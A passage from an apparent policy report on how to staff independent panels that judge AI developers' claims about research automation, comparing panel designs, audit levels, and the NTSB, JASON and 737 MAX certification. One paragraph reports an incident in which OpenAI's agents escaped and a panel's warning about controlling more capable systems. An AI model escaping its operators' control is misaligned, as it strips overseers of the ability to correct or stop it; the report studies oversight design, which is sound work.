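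The argument works better for voting than for investigating. A court can rely on experts for the facts because each side has its own experts, who challenge each other's work. In a dispute over research speed, only the company and perhaps one evaluator have seen the records. If they make the same mistake, nobody at the hearing can point it out. Voting members are easy to find, so the shortage is of people who can prepare the case for them.

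### Five designs and what each does about the shortage

These designs can be combined, and their counts use the assumptions above.

| Design | Effect on the shortage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied experts testify and untied members vote | About 77 possible voters instead of 10 | Members depend on the company's witnesses |
| Members with opposed ties balance each other | 33 possible members | Interests may all point the same way |
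| Ties to one company bar a person only from its case | About 20 possible members for each case | Members may hold shares in a rival |
| Several evaluators report separately | Two or three times as many investigators needed | The scarcest people become scarcer |
| Members come from other countries or disciplines | Many more voters, few more specialists | Clearances, and less technical skill |

**Testimony and votes.** METR's assessment already partly separated testimony from judgement. Anthropic's researchers gave interviews, and METR drew the conclusions. Sam McCandlish said METR had "complete independence", according to ETV Bharat. A panel would separate the roles further, since METR both gathered the evidence and judged it. For the testimony to be useful, the panel would need to choose its own witnesses, question them without a company observer and protect them afterwards. Employees have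 a reason to refuse, because OpenAI dismissed the researcher who dealt with METR. The panel could also question former employees if the company released them from their confidentiality agreements.

Balancing members with opposed ties keeps people with equity and consulting fees in the pool, which grows from 10 to 33. Commercial arbitration has long worked this way. Each side appoints an arbitrator, and those two, or an institution, choose a third to chair. The Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments and found 34 dissents, nearly all written by the arbitrator whom the losing side had appointed. The chair therefore decides contested cases. A balanced panel still needs one competent person without ties, though one is much easier to find than nine. It also works only if the ties pull in opposite directions, which they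 would not if a finding led to regulation of the whole industry.

Experts could be barred only from cases involving companies they have ties to, so a person with Anthropic shares could still judge OpenAI. Suppose a quarter of the 200 outsiders hold shares in the company under assessment and a fifth of the rest receive money from it. That leaves 120, and the clearance and availability conditions cut them to 20, twice as many as under the strict rule. The same people can serve on several cases in turn, and recent employees of rival companies remain eligible. However, a panel judging OpenAI could consist mostly of Anthropic shareholders unless the appointing body also limited how many seats they could hold.

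Two evaluators that study the same question can catch each other's errors. In the earlier example, one evaluator had a 31% chance of wrongly reporting a pace below the threshold. If two evaluators both had to publish and a panel averaged their figures, the chance would fall to 24%, and with three evaluators to 19%. If the company could choose between two reports, the chance would rise to 52%, so the benefit depends on requiring every evaluator to publish.

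A second evaluator may improve a panel's accuracy more than extra voters would. If nine members each had a 65% chance of being right and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 83% of the time, compared with 72% for three members. But if all nine relied on one evaluator's explanation, they would tend to make the same errors, and the panel would be right only about as often as the evaluator.

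OpenAI's four evaluators do not check one another's findings, because each has a different subject, according to thezvi. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a second group, uninvolved in the original work, review disputed findings. They modelled this on a power of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can make a firm pay for a review by an outside expert. Reviewing only the disputes would take far fewer people than repeating every assessment.

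Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and the number of people needed grows quickly with the level. At the lowest, one team works for a few weeks to a few months, relies heavily on what the company says and discloses its conflicts of interest. They very roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months of direct evidence-gathering and costs $1 million or more, with a lead auditor who can hire subcontractors and must observe cooling-off periods. The third requires several accredited auditors over several years, paid by someone other than the company. At the highest, multiple teams with no shared dependencies check the company's claims, and they may need security clearances and members from more than one country. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer can afford that, but there are not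 yet nearly enough people to staff those levels.

Research on auditing AI models suggests that many outside statisticians with little access would not remove the need for a few people with deep access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how far they could see inside the model under test. Size and extra queries mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, but access was decisive for detecting that a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one. Estimating a company's research speed resembles the second task, because the main worry is that the records shown may not be representative. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used models and not company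 records.

**Other countries and disciplines.** An economist from Canada or a statistician from India adds a voting member with few links to Californian companies and makes it less likely that the whole panel shares one outlook. Kalkar and colleagues say evaluation teams need interviewers and data analysts as well as technical testers. They would allow a consortium when no single organisation has the expertise, with one lead body accountable for the result.

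The UN General Assembly has already established an international panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from many countries and serve in a personal capacity. In September 2026 it published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems. A broad panel can thus reach a view within about two months on evidence that others gathered. But the brief gave a general warning, and nobody asked the panel to judge whether a number was above or below two. Foreign members would also have trouble getting American clearances, and a government might suspect them of favouring their own country's developers.

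Combining these designs would require fewer people than a strict panel for each company. One panel of nine independent voters could hold a ten-day hearing for each of five developers a year, which would take 50 days of each member's time. Two teams of six investigators could cover the five developers in turn, as calculated in the previous section, and a second pair of teams could provide the separate reports, for a total of 24 investigators. The voters come from a large pool, but the 24 investigators would be nearly as many as the 27 technical staff on METR's list.

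### Investigating air crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) separates fact-finding from deciding the cause of an accident. When an airliner crashes, it invites the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and others to join the investigation as "parties". Their engineers examine wreckage and flight recorders in groups led by the board's own investigators, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. The parties can propose findings, but they take no part in the board's analysis. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the board's five members, who vote on the probable cause. No more than three may belong to one political party, and the law requires only three to have technical or professional qualifications.

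The arrangement can produce findings that a manufacturer dislikes. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132 people, Boeing helped with the investigation and argued that the evidence pointed to the pilots' use of the rudder. In 1999 the board found that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilots' command. The board can also punish a party that abuses its position. In 2024, after Boeing discussed details of an open investigation with journalists, the board cut off the company's access to investigative information.

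RAND researchers who studied the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) around the end of the 1990s warned that parties facing lawsuits over a crash had a conflict of interest, and that the board's staff was overstretched. They recommended drawing more on government laboratories and universities. The NTSB is evidence that experts with ties to the parties can help find facts, provided that the deciding body has investigators who can tell when a party is steering them. The NTSB employs about 400 people, and a panel of nine part-time voters without technical staff would be much easier to steer.

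Investigating a crash differs from judging AI research automation in several ways. The crash has already happened, and investigators can examine the wreckage. The board can take four and a half years, as it did over the rudder, but an answer that slow would be useless for a research threshold. The board has subpoena power, whereas AI evaluators work by invitation. The parties to a crash investigation also blame each other, since the airline prefers to blame the manufacturer and the manufacturer prefers to blame the pilots. By contrast, usually only Anthropic has the facts about how fast its research is moving.

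### JASON

JASON is a group of a few dozen scientists, mostly academics, that has advised the US government on defence and other technical subjects since 1960. Many members hold high-level clearances, so the government already has cleared experts to consult. Members keep their university jobs and meet for about six weeks each summer, so a professor can serve without giving up her career. JASON therefore loosens the clearance and availability conditions in the worked count, the two that have least to do with competence.

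Some of JASON's work closely resembles judging evidence that others explain. In 2006 it reviewed estimates by the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories of how long the plutonium cores in American nuclear weapons would last. The laboratories had done the experiments, and JASON examined their methods. It agreed that most types would last at least 100 years. Its 1995 study of nuclear testing, which helped President Clinton decide to support a complete test ban, put academics such as Freeman Dyson on the same team as experienced weapons designers from the laboratories. The designers helped write the conclusions as well as explain the evidence, which the NTSB would not have allowed.

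Universities teach the physics behind a nuclear warhead, and a physicist who learned it in 1970 could still use it in 2006. Knowledge of AI training methods may lose much of its value within 18 months, and the companies no longer publish it. The weapons laboratories also belonged to the government, which could order them to open their files, and they had no share price. JASON's independence is also limited, because it relies on government sponsors. In 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's contract lapse, and the group continued only because the agency responsible for nuclear weapons stepped in.

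### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification went further than either of these, because experts employed by the manufacturer made many of the decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these employees individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme, and an FAA office of around 45 people supervised them.

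The 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know how much it had changed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. A House committee found that Boeing had surveyed its employees authorised to act for the FAA that year. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and made it illegal for the company to interfere with their work.

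For decades the FAA made up for its shortage of experts by delegating decisions to people tied to the manufacturers. Flying became very safe during those years, so experts with such ties are evidently capable of honest judgement. The damage came when FAA supervisors no longer knew enough to see which decisions they should have kept. A government would run the same risk if it let AI developers certify their own findings while a small office checked the paperwork. CAISI would supervise five or more companies with a staff smaller than the 184 that IFP wants it to have.

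Boeing's engineers checked the 737 MAX against detailed written rules, and another engineer could repeat their calculations. No accepted method exists for deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research, so an AI developer's staff would have far more room to reach the judgement that suited their employer. The FAA also had the legal power to ground the MAX, and did so three days after the second crash. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no such regulator.
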